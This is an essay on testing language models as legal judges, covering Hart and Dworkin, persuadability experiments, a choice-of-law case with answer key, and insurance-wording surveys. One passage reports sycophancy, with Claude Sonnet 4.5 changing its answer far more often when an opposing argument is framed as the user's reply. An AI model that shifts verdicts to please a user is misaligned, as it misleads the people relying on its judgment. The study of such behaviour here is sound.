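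An opponent can accept this and still say that nothing makes either answer true, because if lawyers disagree after learning every fact about the contract and about what the legislators thought, there is nothing left to be right about. Dworkin replies with a game about Dickens's character David Copperfield. Players may claim things that Dickens never wrote, as long as the claim explains the novel better than its opposite does. No experiment could settle whether David had an affair with his friend Steerforth, but players who disagree about it have reasons for their views and can tell when the other side has a good argument. A philosopher who told them that no answer was better than another would probably form his own opinions if he joined the game.

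Dworkin thinks law is a similar enterprise, in which a legal claim is true if it fits better than its opposite with the political theory that best justifies the settled law. In a developed legal system with much settled law, exact ties should be rare. He accepts that this depends on how lawyers in a given country argue. If they could assert only what a lawmaker had laid down, Tom's case would have no right answer. The theory also depends on most evaluative questions, including those outside law, having right answers, as Guest (2016) explains in *Dworkin's 'one-right-answer' thesis*.

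H. L. A. Hart, the English philosopher whose account of law Dworkin was attacking, had set out the opposing view in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of his book *The Concept of Law* (1961). In his example, a rule banning vehicles from a park clearly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers a child's electric toy car. Its makers wanted peace and quiet but never decided how much of it to give up for children's games. More detailed drafting would help only up to a point, because nobody can foresee every combination of facts. Rules of interpretation can't eliminate the uncertainty either, because they also use general words that need interpreting.

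At that point, Hart says, whoever applies the rule makes something like a "choice between open alternatives". The choice need not be arbitrary, since a judge decides whether the rule covers the toy car by whether it resembles the clear cases in ways that can reasonably be defended as relevant and close enough. *H.L.A. Hart's Lost Essay*, about a paper Hart wrote in 1956, describes this discretion as a middle ground between arbitrary choice and applying a determinate rule. In the roof dispute, Hart would probably look at whether Dana took reasonable care with the open section, because he uses reasonable care as an example of a standard that nobody can fully specify in advance.

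Hart and Dworkin both expect judges to give reasons and good lawyers to disagree. Dworkin thinks the principles behind the settled law still favour one side when lawyers disagree, even if only slightly, while Hart thinks that in some cases they leave the judge free to choose. The expert's reading of the model answers doesn't show which of them is right. Hart would predict two sound analyses with opposite conclusions, but Dworkin could say that one of them fits the settled law slightly less well and that the expert, like the judges on the original panel, had no way to demonstrate which.

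### Error and arbitrariness

If Dworkin is right, every flip on a question such as whether a contract is valid includes a wrong answer. A model that splits 14 to 6 is wrong at least six times in 20, and possibly 14 times. The court's ruling doesn't prove which answer is right, because the majority could have been mistaken. But Dworkin makes an exception for some decisions. Where the law allows a sentence of three to five years, he says, the judge has no duty to choose either end of the range. So even on his view, a model that moves from three years to five on the same file has not necessarily made a legal error.

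If Hart is right, neither answer has to be wrong, but some flips on split decisions will still be errors. A dissenting judge may have misread a clear statute. Other questions were open when the court heard them but have since been settled. A published ruling by a federal appeals court normally binds later panels of the same court, so the Colorado question now has a right answer there, unless a later decision has changed the law. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme use similar reasoning when they say a good model should agree with the courts a little more than half the time, since each ruling moved the law towards the winner. A model that balances the interests sensibly but overlooks a binding precedent gives the wrong answer.

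Even when a question really is open, a flip in the answer can be unfair. Virginia's highest court permanently removed Judge James Shull from the bench after he settled a difficult custody dispute by tossing a coin. Even if the law allowed either arrangement and both would have been equally good for the child, the parents were entitled to a decision based on reasons.

On the Colorado question, Gemini 1.5 argued for each side ten times. The reasons it gave make its answers look better than a coin toss, but they can't explain why a particular run came out one way, because the same text led to the opposite argument in other runs. If a court relied on these answers, two people could bring that case on the same day and get opposite rulings, and the court could not point to any difference between them.

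Courts already run a lottery when they assign cases to judges who disagree, so they aren't free of arbitrariness either, and one could argue that a lottery at least gives everyone the same chance. But on Hart's account, a judge who makes an open choice adds to a line of cases that later judges can follow, so the second person with the same dispute should get the same result. A model that starts each session afresh can't follow its own earlier choices unless its developers give it a record of them.

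Developers could also make a model perfectly repeatable by storing its first answer to each text and returning it whenever the same text comes back. The model would then pass every test on identical text, but its answers would be just as arbitrary, and somebody who submitted the same case with one extra comma might get the opposite result. Testing for arbitrariness therefore requires paraphrases as well as exact repeats.

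A tester can call a flip arbitrary without assuming that the question has one right answer, which calling it an error would require. The tester only has to show that the two versions describe the same case and that nothing else justifies different answers. Lawyers who disagree about Hart and Dworkin, or about who should win, could still agree on both points.

### When the advocate changes

In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) simulated contests between AI advocates, keeping the facts of each case the same while changing the arguments. They used 15 split decisions, five each from the American dataset, the Court of Appeal of England and Wales, and the Irish Supreme Court. Four models acted as advocates and wrote arguments of up to 300 words for each side. Twenty model set-ups acted as judges, some using the same models as the advocates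 and others using different ones. Each judge received the facts, the legal question and one argument for each party, with the two arguments written by different advocates.

Because nobody knows the right answers, the researchers measured how much the outcome depended on who wrote the arguments. Each advocate appeared at random on either side of every case, so a judge that ignored the advocates should let each of them win about half the time. If one advocate wins $m_1$ times and the other $m_2$ times in $n$ contests, the judge's persuadability for that pair is

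$$p_2 = \frac{|m_1 - m_2|}{2n}$$

If one advocate wins 75% of the contests, the measure is 0.25. It is never negative, so chance alone pushes its average above zero. Each pair of advocates met about 100 times before each judge under each set of instructions, and a judge that ignored the advocates would still score about 0.04 on average. The advocates' real effect is therefore somewhat smaller than the average scores suggest.

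The table shows results for five of the 20 set-ups. The first two columns of results convert the scores into win rates.

| Judge | Stronger advocate wins, average of all pairs | Stronger advocate wins, most unequal pair | Changes its answer after one opposing argument | Changes its answer when the two sides swap order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% | 73% | 11% | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (3.1 in the last two columns) | 61% | 67% | 7% | 11% |
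| GPT-5.1 | 61% | 72% | 17% | 17% |
| DeepSeek 3.1, without reasoning | 69% | 90% | 76% | 16% |
| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 59% | 63% | 82% | 58% |

GPT-5 nano is easily swayed, although it appears to be the least persuadable judge in the first two columns. A judge that can't tell a good argument from a bad one will not favour the better advocate, so it can score well there. To check for this, Suttle and Lillis had each model decide the case without any arguments, then showed it an argument for the other side only. GPT-5 nano changed its answer 82% of the time. The large models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI mostly kept theirs, which suggests that they had formed a view of the case.

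Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its answer 55% of the time, instead of 11%, when the researchers presented the opposing argument as a user's reply to the model's earlier answer. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with the user. A tester who asks for a second opinion in the same conversation will partly measure that tendency.

Two law graduates also compared 180 pairs of arguments for the same side of the same case and chose the one more likely to persuade a judge. They agreed on only 100 pairs, when chance alone would produce 90 on average. Both rated GPT-5.1's arguments highest, as the AI judges did, though one graduate's preference could be due to chance. Neither rated GPT-4o's arguments lowest, although the AI judges consistently did. The AI judges may therefore be responding to features that the graduates thought unimportant. But the graduates' ratings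 are a weak standard, because the two agreed so little with each other and neither was a judge.

### Where rewording ends and argument begins

Swapping the order of the two sides is the closest thing to a paraphrase test in this study. The facts and arguments stay the same, and Suttle and Lillis treat the order as legally irrelevant. The swap changed the result in 11% to 58% of the contests between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, depending on the judge. These were the contests where the advocates differed most in strength and the better argument should have been easiest to recognise.

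To rule out run-to-run noise, the researchers compared these flips with how consistently each model decided the cases without any arguments. The models gave their most common answer between 71% and 97% of the time, and the researchers concluded that swapping the order almost always had a substantially larger effect than noise. However, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave its most common answer 92% of the time, which means that two runs on the same case will give different answers between 8% and 15% of the time, because either run can depart from the usual answer. Its 11% flip rate could therefore be entirely noise. The same is true of five of the 20 set-ups. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, noise explains a flip rate of at most 6%, and the observed rate was 18%, so the order probably did matter. Submitting the same full text, with both arguments, twice would be a better control for all the set-ups.

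Changing the advocate is not a paraphrase, because a new advocate may raise a new point. Lee's lawyer could argue that if Dana had finished on 1 May, the roof would have been closed when the rain came three days later. If one submission makes this point and the other leaves it out, a judge may be right to decide them differently. If both make the point and one adds that the carpet was a treasured family heirloom, the judge should reach the same answer on who is responsible. It is harder to say what should happen when both make the point but one explains it badly. A good judge might understand it anyway, but part of an advocate's job is to make sure the judge does.

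Suttle and Lillis tried to separate what an argument contains from how well it is written. They had an advocate model argue against itself, giving only one side a summary of the arguments from the real case. The side with the summary won more often in all eight match-ups, so the legal content made some difference, but the margin was usually small, with win rates between 51% and 68%. Other results are harder to defend on legal grounds. The four Qwen set-ups favoured whichever side made more arguments, while Gemini 3 Pro favoured the side that made fewer.

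A tester could list the points in each submission and require the same answer whenever the lists match, but lawyers may disagree about whether a reworded submission makes the same points. When two research assistants counted the separate arguments in 50 submissions, they agreed on the number for only one submission, mainly because one of them split arguments more finely than the other. They agreed moderately well on what type of argument came first, last or mattered most.

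Until lawyers have a shared method for this, it seems safer for a paraphrase test to reword only the statement of facts and leave the parties' arguments unchanged. A separate test can then measure the effect of advocacy. Suttle and Lillis think the question of how much effect is too much is ultimately political. Suttle told Legal Futures that the more persuadable a judge is, the greater the advantage for people who can afford the best advocates.

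## A traffic accident case written to have a correct answer

In *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2024) wrote a case that they thought the law could settle, unlike the hard questions in split decisions, whose answers remain in doubt. They gave the case to 61 US federal judges, who each had 50 minutes to decide it.

A car crash badly injures Beatrice Parker while her friend Gary Rodgers is driving. A court has already valued her pain, scarring and lost enjoyment of life at $750,000. Under Nebraska law Rodgers owes all of it, about half from his own pocket. Under Kansas law, as it stood when the judges took part in 2017 and 2018, he owes only $250,000. Each judge takes over the case from a colleague who has fallen ill, and must decide only whether Kansas or Nebraska law applies. The file contains the colleague's findings, a memorandum from each side, and the real cases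 and statutes the memoranda cite.

After the crash Rodgers moves to Wyoming or South Dakota, and the court there has to choose between the other two states' laws. Wyoming follows a rule called *lex loci delicti*, which applies the law of the state where the accident happened. South Dakota has a looser standard, which applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. Klerman and Spamann took this to be the state where both people lived at the time. In every version the crash happens in one state and both people live in the other, so Wyoming's rule and South Dakota's standard give opposite answers.

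The researchers also varied which of the two people deserved more sympathy. The flattering details included working as a paramedic and caring for a sick aunt, and the unflattering ones included dealing drugs and inheriting a large estate. Combining the three changes, each with two settings, produced eight versions of the case.

| Court in | Crash in | Both lived in | More sympathetic | Correct law, by design | Judges who chose it |
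|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming | Kansas | Nebraska | Parker | Kansas | 1 of 3 |
| Wyoming | Kansas | Nebraska | Rodgers | Kansas | 2 of 2 |
| Wyoming | Nebraska | Kansas | Parker | Nebraska | 4 of 4 |
| Wyoming | Nebraska | Kansas | Rodgers | Nebraska | 3 of 4 |
| South Dakota | Kansas | Nebraska | Parker | Nebraska | 7 of 13 |
| South Dakota | Kansas | Nebraska | Rodgers | Nebraska | 9 of 12 |
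| South Dakota | Nebraska | Kansas | Parker | Kansas | 2 of 11 |
| South Dakota | Nebraska | Kansas | Rodgers | Kansas | 4 of 12 |

This counterfactual test has known correct answers. Changing which person is sympathetic should not change the answer. Moving the lawsuit from Wyoming to South Dakota should reverse it, and so should swapping the state of the crash with the state where the two people lived. Making both of these changes should restore the original answer. The eight versions form 28 pairs, of which 12 should get the same answer and 16 should get opposite answers, so a model that always chose Nebraska would fail more than half of the pairs.

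### How the judges and the models did

The judges chose the law that the answer key required in 32 of 61 cases, or 52%. They did better under Wyoming's rule (10 of 13) than under South Dakota's standard (22 of 48), but with only 13 judges in the Wyoming group, coin tosses would produce ten or more correct answers about one time in 22. Klerman and Spamann conclude that they have "at best weak evidence" that the law affected the decisions at all, or that rules constrain judges more than standards do. In an earlier version of the paper, *Law Matters–Less Than We Thought* (2021), they had described the evidence on rules as stronger.

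The judges favoured Nebraska, where Parker would receive the full amount. They applied the Kansas cap in 31% of cases, when the key required it in 46%. This preference alone could produce their score. Suppose they had ignored which version they were reading, and each had chosen Nebraska with a probability of 69%. Kansas was correct for 28 of the judges and Nebraska for 33, so the share of correct answers would on average have been

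$$\frac{28 \times 0.31 + 33 \times 0.69}{61} \approx 52\%$$

Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, gave the same materials to OpenAI's GPT-5. They ran each of the eight versions 25 times, and all 200 answers matched the key. The answers did not change when they told the model it was in an experiment and listed the features they had varied. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme had found that older models often contradicted themselves when given identical text about split decisions. GPT-5 never contradicted itself here, but the 200 runs repeat eight texts about one accident, so they are weak evidence of how often it would err across different disputes.

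GPT-5's training data may have included Klerman and Spamann's paper. When Posner and Saran asked it where the materials came from, it could not identify the source, though it sometimes credited the law professor Cass Sunstein. They also worried that it might draw on the Kansas Supreme Court's 2019 decision to strike down the cap, but when they asked it about the file, it answered that Kansas had a cap, as the file states. GPT-5 doesn't seem to have recognised the case, though neither check proves that the paper was absent from its training data.

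Google's Gemini 3 Pro also matched the answer key every time. Gemini 2.5 Pro matched it in 92% of runs, GPT-4o in 90%, o4-mini in 79%, Llama 4 Maverick in 75%, and both Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4.1 in 50%. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier.

GPT-4.1 scored 50% because it always applied the law of the state where the two people lived. This was right every time under South Dakota's standard and wrong every time under Wyoming's rule. A tester who changed only which party was sympathetic would have seen no flips, although half of the answers were wrong. Moving the lawsuit to the other state exposes the fault, because the answer should change but doesn't.

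GPT-4o also had a weakness that its 90% score doesn't show. All 21 of its mistakes came in the South Dakota versions where the correct answer was Kansas. If Posner and Saran ran it as often as GPT-5, it got 21 of those 50 runs wrong. A third of the mistaken opinions mentioned that Nebraska has no cap.

### Is the key correct?

The answer key is fairly secure for Wyoming, although the state's rule allows an exception for public policy. Two of the three judges who departed from the rule invoked that exception, and both mentioned the cap. The key is more doubtful for South Dakota. Its standard comes from the Restatement, an influential summary of American law, which tells courts to consider where the injury and the careless conduct happened, where the parties lived and where their relationship was centred. A comment adds that a shared home state is "likely" to matter most for damages, and South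 Dakota's highest court followed this approach in both cases in the file. Klerman and Spamann argue that the court thereby turned the standard into something close to a rule. Posner and Saran disagree, because the Restatement and the cases allow exceptions for several reasons, including the court's view of which state has the better law.

Posner and Saran quote a judge who applied Kansas law although both people had lived in Nebraska. The judge noted that Rodgers had rented the car and inherited property in Kansas and that Parker had been treated there, and called the shared home state "trivial" by comparison. That seems a defensible way to apply a standard about relationships. But the judge also suggested that Rodgers might have lived in Nebraska only because he was in prison there. According to the file, both people had lived in Nebraska all their lives, and Posner and Saran's appendix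 lists the judge's remark as a factual error.

The prison term appears to belong to the unflattering portrait of Rodgers. If so, a detail that the researchers added only to reduce sympathy, and that was supposed to be legally irrelevant, gave at least one judge a basis for a legal argument about where Rodgers really lived. A tester who changes a person's background should check whether the new details could affect any legal question in the case as well as the reader's feelings.

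The judges' written reasons help separate bad reasoning from legitimate choices. Of the 26 judges who departed from the key in the South Dakota versions, 14 said that the two people lived in different states, because Rodgers had since moved. This is a mistake on any reading of the standard, since the legal test is where people lived when the accident happened. If we count only these 14 answers and the three departures from Wyoming's rule as errors, the judges' score rises from 52% to 72%. That is still well below GPT-5's score, but much of the original gap depended on how one reads the word "likely".

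Nine of the 17 judges who wrongly chose Nebraska got the date of residence wrong, and so did five of the nine who wrongly chose Kansas and thereby imposed the cap. The mistake was about equally common whether it helped Parker or hurt her, which suggests that judges were not using Rodgers's move as an excuse to avoid the cap.

Even with a perfect answer key, the experiment can't establish whether rules constrain judges more than standards do, because the two states' laws differ in content as well as form. Wyoming's rule favours the place of the accident, while South Dakota's standard favours the parties' shared home. Judges who like the traditional approach of applying the law of the place of the accident will therefore appear obedient in Wyoming and disobedient in South Dakota. Klerman and Spamann recognise this problem. In a summary that Lutzi (2023) published as *Law Matters—Less Than We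 Thought, by Holger Spamann & Daniel M. Klerman*, they say that judges who should have applied the modern standard tended to follow the place of the accident instead. The tendency was slight, at 26 of 48. GPT-4.1's preference for the home state would have the opposite effect, making standards appear to bind a decision-maker and rules appear not to. Separating form from content would take a rule and a standard that both favour the place of the accident, and another rule and standard that both favour the shared home.

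Cap avoidance has the same difficulty. The judges applied the cap at the same rate, 31%, in both states, which was 8 percentage points below the required rate in Wyoming and 17 points below it in South Dakota. Posner and Saran suggest that the looser standard gave judges more freedom to avoid the cap, but the gaps differ only because a larger share of the South Dakota judges happened to get a version that required it. Among judges who should have applied the cap, three of five did so in Wyoming and six of 23 in South Dakota. That comparison is more informative, but five judges are too few to support a conclusion. Posner and Saran accept that they can't be sure the bias exists. Klerman's *Bias in Choice of Law* provides some evidence of it outside the laboratory, with signs that judges favour plaintiffs in real disputes over which law governs a vehicle accident.

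### Would a good judge follow the key?

If some of the judges knew that the law required the cap and avoided it anyway, whether they made an error depends on what judges are supposed to do. Formalists think judges should apply established rules and precedents even when they dislike the result. Legal realists think judges also respond to fairness, policy and politics, and many realists consider this a proper part of the job. Hart and Dworkin disagreed about whether the law always supplies an answer, but a realist can accept that Wyoming's rule supplies one here and still think a judge may sometimes refuse to give it.

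On the formalist reading, the judges failed. A difference of half a million dollars depended on which judge heard the case, and Rodgers would have had to pay a large share of it himself. If a cap is unjust, legislatures can repeal it, and higher courts can strike it down after hearing argument on that question. A judge who avoids the cap by describing Nebraska as the more closely connected state gives an appeal court no reasoning to review on whether the cap is unjust. None of the 17 South Dakota judges who wrongly avoided the cap mentioned the cap in their reasons.

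A realist would see the same decisions as attempts to do justice. The file describes Parker's injuries in gruesome detail, and a cap gives the most seriously hurt people the smallest share of their losses. Fourteen state supreme courts have struck down caps on this type of damages. When the Kansas court joined them in 2019, it relied on the right to a jury trial, but judges who had resisted the cap a year or two earlier were at least moving in the direction the law later took. On this view, GPT-5's perfect score is worrying because a judge who never departs from the rules will produce some results that the public finds intolerable.

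Posner and Saran lean towards the realists but leave open whether the models are becoming better or worse than human judges. The realist defence can excuse a judge who weighed the cap against the rule, but not one who misread the date on which residence counts, and more than half of the South Dakota departures rested on that mistake. The judges' written reasons may omit their motives, so nobody can count how many of the other departures were acts of conscience.

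The 52% probably understates how well these judges apply the law at work. They had less than an hour, with no clerks or colleagues to consult, and no appeal court would review their decisions. Klerman and Spamann relate their findings to earlier research suggesting that the law has limited influence on judges whose decisions face neither appeals nor public scrutiny.

### Sympathy and precedent in a war crimes appeal

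An earlier experiment, reported in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2016), did find that sympathy affected judges. Spamann and Klöhn gave US federal judges an appeal based on a real case at the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A trial court had convicted a military chief of aiding crimes committed by an allied army. The judges had to decide whether the law required him to have directed his help specifically at those crimes. Half received a precedent for upholding the conviction, and half a precedent for overturning it. The defendant either was remorseful and had gone on to work for reconciliation, or was unrepentant and had ridiculed the tribunal.

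The precedent had no detectable effect on the judges' decisions, but they upheld one defendant's conviction 45 percentage points more often than the other's. Their written reasons discussed the precedent and never mentioned the defendant's character. Changing the defendant revealed an influence that a test of only the quality of the reasons would have missed.

Posner and Saran (2026), in *Judge AI*, repeated this experiment with GPT-4o. The model upheld the conviction about 22 points less often when the precedent favoured overturning it, and the defendant's character made no significant difference. Law students had behaved in much the same way. Posner and Saran treat this as evidence against the model, since few people would want students as judges. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports a lecture in which Posner repeated the argument. The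 argument seems weak, because students may be unfit to judge for reasons such as never having run a trial or assessed a witness, and still be better than experienced judges at ignoring a defendant's character.

This case has no single correct answer, because the tribunal's earlier decisions were persuasive, not binding, and a judge could lawfully reject either precedent. The design supports only two weaker expectations: a precedent should make decisions that agree with it more likely, and sympathy should not matter. The second expectation is debatable because, as Posner and Saran note, a judge might take later remorse as a sign that the defendant never intended the crimes.

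The researchers later repeated GPT-4o's 100 runs with the same settings, including the seed numbers meant to make its random choices repeatable, and 24 of the 100 decisions came out differently. The overall effects of precedent and sympathy barely changed, so a consistency test can find a stable average even when many individual decisions change between runs.

Posner and Saran then asked the model to say, as a legal scholar, whether the trial court had been correct, instead of deciding, as a judge, whether to uphold the decision. On a pure question of law the two answers should nearly always agree. But the model now disagreed with the trial court much more often when the precedent favoured overturning the conviction, and the defendant's character made a significant difference. Posner and Saran describe the model as more readily endorsing the conviction of the *sympathetic* man, and they present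 this as a resemblance to the judges, who in fact did the reverse.

When newer models received the complete file, sympathy had a significant effect in four of eight tests, and in one of those four it worked against the sympathetic man. Posner and Saran suggest that GPT-4o had missed the sympathetic details because it received summaries of the longest documents. That explanation is hard to accept because they also report that those details appeared only in the shorter documents, which GPT-4o received in full.

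### Where a tester can write the answer

Because Klerman and Spamann wrote the case, they had versions that differed in known ways and an answer for each, which court records rarely provide. They did not have to trust a majority of judges or wait for an appeal to establish the answers.

A case can be written to have a correct answer only if the question is simple enough for its author to answer in advance. A tester could give the roof dispute a correct answer by adding a clause that sets damages for lateness at £50 a day, so that Dana owes £400 for eight days. Whether Dana must also pay for the carpet would still be uncertain, and that is the question Lee would want a judge to decide. Similarly, GPT-5's 200 correct answers show that it can find the applicable rule in a long file and ignore distractions, but they don't show how it would handle the Colorado free speech question, on which the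 appeal judges disagreed. The correct answer can also change when the law does. Kansas no longer has a cap, so a court deciding Parker's case today could award her the full amount under either state's law.

A tester could check an answer key by asking specialists to decide every version without seeing the intended answers. If the specialists disagreed about South Dakota's standard, the four South Dakota versions would no longer have a usable key, and the other four would mostly test whether a model can identify where a car crashed and stick to Wyoming's rule. The South Dakota versions could still test whether sympathy affects a model's answer, as long as nothing in the two descriptions of Rodgers is relevant to where he lived.

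## Insurance wording judged by ordinary readers

Klerman and Spamann could write an answer key because the law determined which state's rule applied. An answer key for the ordinary meaning of a word can't be derived from the law in that way, but a survey can supply one. American judges often read contracts and statutes the way an ordinary English speaker would. *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) quotes Chief Justice John Roberts, who suggested at a hearing that polling 100 ordinary speakers would probably be the most useful way to settle such questions. The way people use a word largely determines its ordinary meaning, whereas the votes of Strasbourg judges are only evidence of what the Convention requires.

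### A trampoline in the ground

James Snell, a landscaper in Alabama, installed an in-ground trampoline in a family's back garden. He dug the pit, laid drains and built retaining walls with a wooden cap. A few years later a girl fell off the trampoline and hit her face on the wood, and her father sued Snell. Snell's insurance covered injuries arising from "landscaping", but his insurer refused to defend him. A trial judge sided with the insurer, partly because the everyday meaning of "landscaping" did not include installing a trampoline.

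Judge Branch (2024), writing for a panel of three appeal judges in *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Company*, upheld that result without deciding what "landscaping" means. The court relied instead on Snell's insurance application, which is part of the policy under Alabama law. He had answered "No" when it asked whether he built recreational or playground equipment. The outcome is therefore not evidence of what people call landscaping. Purushothama's team illustrate their test questions with a shortened version of the dispute, about a contractor called John. Their version leaves out the application, so the court's outcome would be the wrong label for it.

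Another judge on the panel, Kevin Newsom, agreed with the outcome but wrote separately to suggest that judges consider consulting language models about ordinary meaning. He reasoned that models are trained on an enormous range of everyday writing and so might predict how people use words. After reading ChatGPT's answers, he thought Snell's work just might be landscaping. In a later case, *United States v. Deleon*, he asked three models ten times each what "physically restrained" means. He wrote that if a model's answers shared a "common core", one could be more confident that they reflected the correct meaning.

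Newsom treated consistency as evidence of accuracy. In *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help*, Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman put his trampoline question to two models ten times each in March 2025. GPT-4 answered yes eight times and leaned towards yes twice. Gemini 1.5 leaned towards no all ten times, usually with the phrase "generally not considered". Each model passes the common-core test, yet their answers conflict. Asking several models, as Newsom did in *Deleon*, would have exposed this conflict, but not a mistake that all of them share.

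### Nine ways to ask one question

Purushothama and colleagues tested models on 138 short insurance disputes that other researchers wrote in 2023, based on real policies. In one, Steve's car policy covers damage to the car and its accessories, and a minor accident damages his GPS device. Those researchers had asked 1,338 American native speakers of English whether the policies covered such claims. People could answer yes, no or "can't decide", and each dispute received about 30 answers.

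Purushothama's team put each dispute to 15 models in nine forms that differed only in the final question. For John the contractor, the forms relate as follows.

| Question | Answer if John is covered | Compared with the first form |
|---|---|---|
| Is John covered, yes or no? | Yes | |
| Is John covered, no or yes? | Yes | Same |
| Do you agree that John is covered? | Yes | Same |
| Do you disagree that John is not covered? | Yes | Same |
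| Is John not covered? | No | Reversed |
| Do you agree that John is not covered? | No | Reversed |
| Do you disagree that John is covered? | No | Reversed |
| A. John is covered. B. John is not covered. | A | A letter replaces yes or no |
| A. John is not covered. B. John is covered. | B | The letter changes with the order |

The researchers converted every reply to "covered" or "not covered" before comparing them, so a flip here is a change of verdict, not just a change from yes to no. All nine forms produced the same verdict in only 9 of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute. If each verdict had been decided by a coin toss, all nine would have matched one time in 256, or in about eight combinations.

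That count is strict, because a combination fails if even one of its nine answers differs. The published figures also imply that two forms picked at random led to different verdicts 47% of the time across all the models and 31% of the time for GPT-4. Coin tosses would differ 50% of the time.

Some of the flips come from models whose answers hardly depended on the question. Three models gave the same answer to the plain yes/no question in all 138 disputes. A model that always says yes and always picks the same letter would split its verdicts five to four on every dispute, and the smallest instruction-trained Llama model split five to four on 129 of them. The four forms in which "yes" means "covered" would not have revealed this problem on their own.

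Three of the four forms that contain "disagree" or a negative statement, plus the list that puts "covered" first, produced 67% of the verdicts that differed from a model's own majority verdict. GPT-4 gave the same verdict on all five of the other forms in 92 of the 138 disputes. Part of its problem was therefore with negation rather than the meaning of "landscaping" or "accessory". That is still a serious fault in a tool for reading contracts, which are full of exclusions and exceptions.

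A reader can check all nine forms, and one is doubtful. English speakers often answer "no" to "Is John not covered?" to mean that he isn't covered. The researchers' scheme would record that answer as "covered", which could produce a false flip. But this form accounted for only 8% of the minority verdicts, so it cannot explain much of the result.

### How closely the models matched people

Purushothama and colleagues subtracted the probability each model gave to "not covered" from the probability it gave to "covered", then compared the difference with the share of people who had said "covered". They measured the fit by $R^2$, the proportion of the variation in people's answers that a straight-line fit to the model's answers explains. GPT-4 had the best fit, 0.60, on the plain yes/no form. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model reached 0.52 on its best form, and no other model got above 0.27. On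 one of the negative forms, the same Llama model was more likely to answer "covered" where fewer people had chosen it.

A perfect score was out of reach because 30 people are a small sample. If the true shares were spread evenly between 0 and 100%, a model that predicted every share exactly would still score only about 0.94. GPT-4 scored well below that, and its predictions overstated how far people agree. On the fitted line, about 30% of people said "covered" where GPT-4 gave the opposite answer with complete certainty, and about 18% did not say "covered" where GPT-4 gave that answer with complete certainty.

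GPT-4 correctly predicted the majority's answer in 83% of disputes, compared with 61% for a program that always says "covered". The 83% is slightly inflated because the researchers used the survey answers to choose the cut-off between the two verdicts. They mention a similar result by Eric Martínez, who found that GPT-4 matched the lay majority on 78% of questions from decided American cases. Martínez concludes that models can track public consensus at least as reliably as courts do. Purushothama's team reply that judges should hesitate before trusting a system that is wrong a fifth of the time. Such a model may improve on a judge's own guess about how the public speaks, but it is a poor replacement for a survey if the parties can afford one.

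One of GPT-4's apparent mistakes shows why the model and the survey respondents need to be asked closely matched questions. Belinda's home policy covers damage from a sudden "flow of water from an internal source". She fills her bathtub with paint to dip her sculptures in, the tub cracks, and paint ruins her walls. Only 17% of respondents said the policy covered this, presumably because paint is not water, while GPT-4 strongly favoured "covered". But GPT-4, unlike the respondents, was told to consider only how ordinary speakers would understand "internal source", and a bathtub is inside the house. GPT-4 may have correctly judged that the tub was an internal source without considering whether paint counts as water.

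### Two thousand rewordings of a dispute

In *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges* (2025), the legal scholar Jonathan Choi reworded whole disputes instead of only the question. He had Claude 3.5 write 2,000 paraphrases of each of five contract scenarios, then measured how models divided their probability between the two possible readings. He found that the results were highly sensitive to the phrasing, the choice of model and the method of processing the output.

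Choi took his scenarios from an article by Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman, who had proposed that courts use language models to interpret contracts. In their reply, *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), Arbel and Hoffman object that Choi reports how widely the probabilities spread but not how often the verdict changes. Using his published numbers for GPT-4.1, they estimated how often it changed in each of the five scenarios. The estimates were at most 1.8% and 3.0% of the rewordings in two scenarios, 2% to 9% in a third, and 28% to 52% and 31% to 47% in the other two.

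Arbel and Hoffman are defending their own method, and they have not published the calculation. The pattern is still believable, because flips cluster in close cases. But it also weakens their proposal, because parties litigate over wording when both readings are plausible, and all five scenarios came from hard-fought appeals. In two of them, a judge's choice of words could have determined the model's answer.

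A changed verdict is not necessarily an error either. Purushothama and colleagues note that Choi's paraphrases, which also covered the question and the disputed term, sometimes changed the wording substantially. Replacing "landscaping" with "garden work" would be harmless in a story about Snell's career, but it invalidates a test of what "landscaping" means.

The results also depend on how a model's answers are read. Choi measured a model's confidence in two ways, and Arbel and Hoffman calculate that in one scenario the first measure implies flips on at least 28% of the rewordings and the second on at most 3.5%. The first measure uses the probabilities of the reply's opening word, a kind of scoring that *Flaw or Artifact?* criticises. Purushothama's team scored their models in the same way. They compared the opening word with the full reply for one Llama model, and the two contradicted each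 other in only about 1% of cases. But that model had no instruction training, and Arbel and Hoffman cite research in which the opening word and the full reply disagreed more than 60% of the time for instruction-trained models. The check is therefore weak support for the scores of GPT-4 and the other instruction-trained models.

### Do people disagree more than models?

Arbel and Hoffman also ask what the models should be compared with. In another part of Choi's study, people and models judged whether words apply to borderline things, such as whether a taco is a sandwich. Arbel and Hoffman calculate that the typical person's answer was 21 to 23 points from the average answer, compared with 19.7 for GPT-4.1, 22.9 for Claude Opus 4.1 and 24.1 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

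So a model predicts public opinion about as well as one randomly chosen person does. That is a low standard for a tool that Newsom hoped would show how people in general use words. If individuals miss the average by 22 points, the mean of 30 people's answers will miss it by roughly $22/\sqrt{30} \approx 4$ points, so a small survey would be far more accurate than any of the three models.

Arbel and Hoffman's main experiment makes a stronger case for models, using a different kind of ground truth. Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein (2026), in *Generative Misinterpretation*, had argued that models are not yet fit for use in judges' chambers, and that no experiment could prove otherwise because there is "no accessible source of ground truth for legal meaning". Arbel and Hoffman created such a source by hiding a negotiated term in real contracts and asking lay readers, practising lawyers and models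 to predict it. Lay readers chose correctly about half the time, twice the rate expected by chance. Lawyers were right 59% of the time and models 88%. Models from different companies, given varied instructions, kept choosing the same term, while people disagreed with each other much more.

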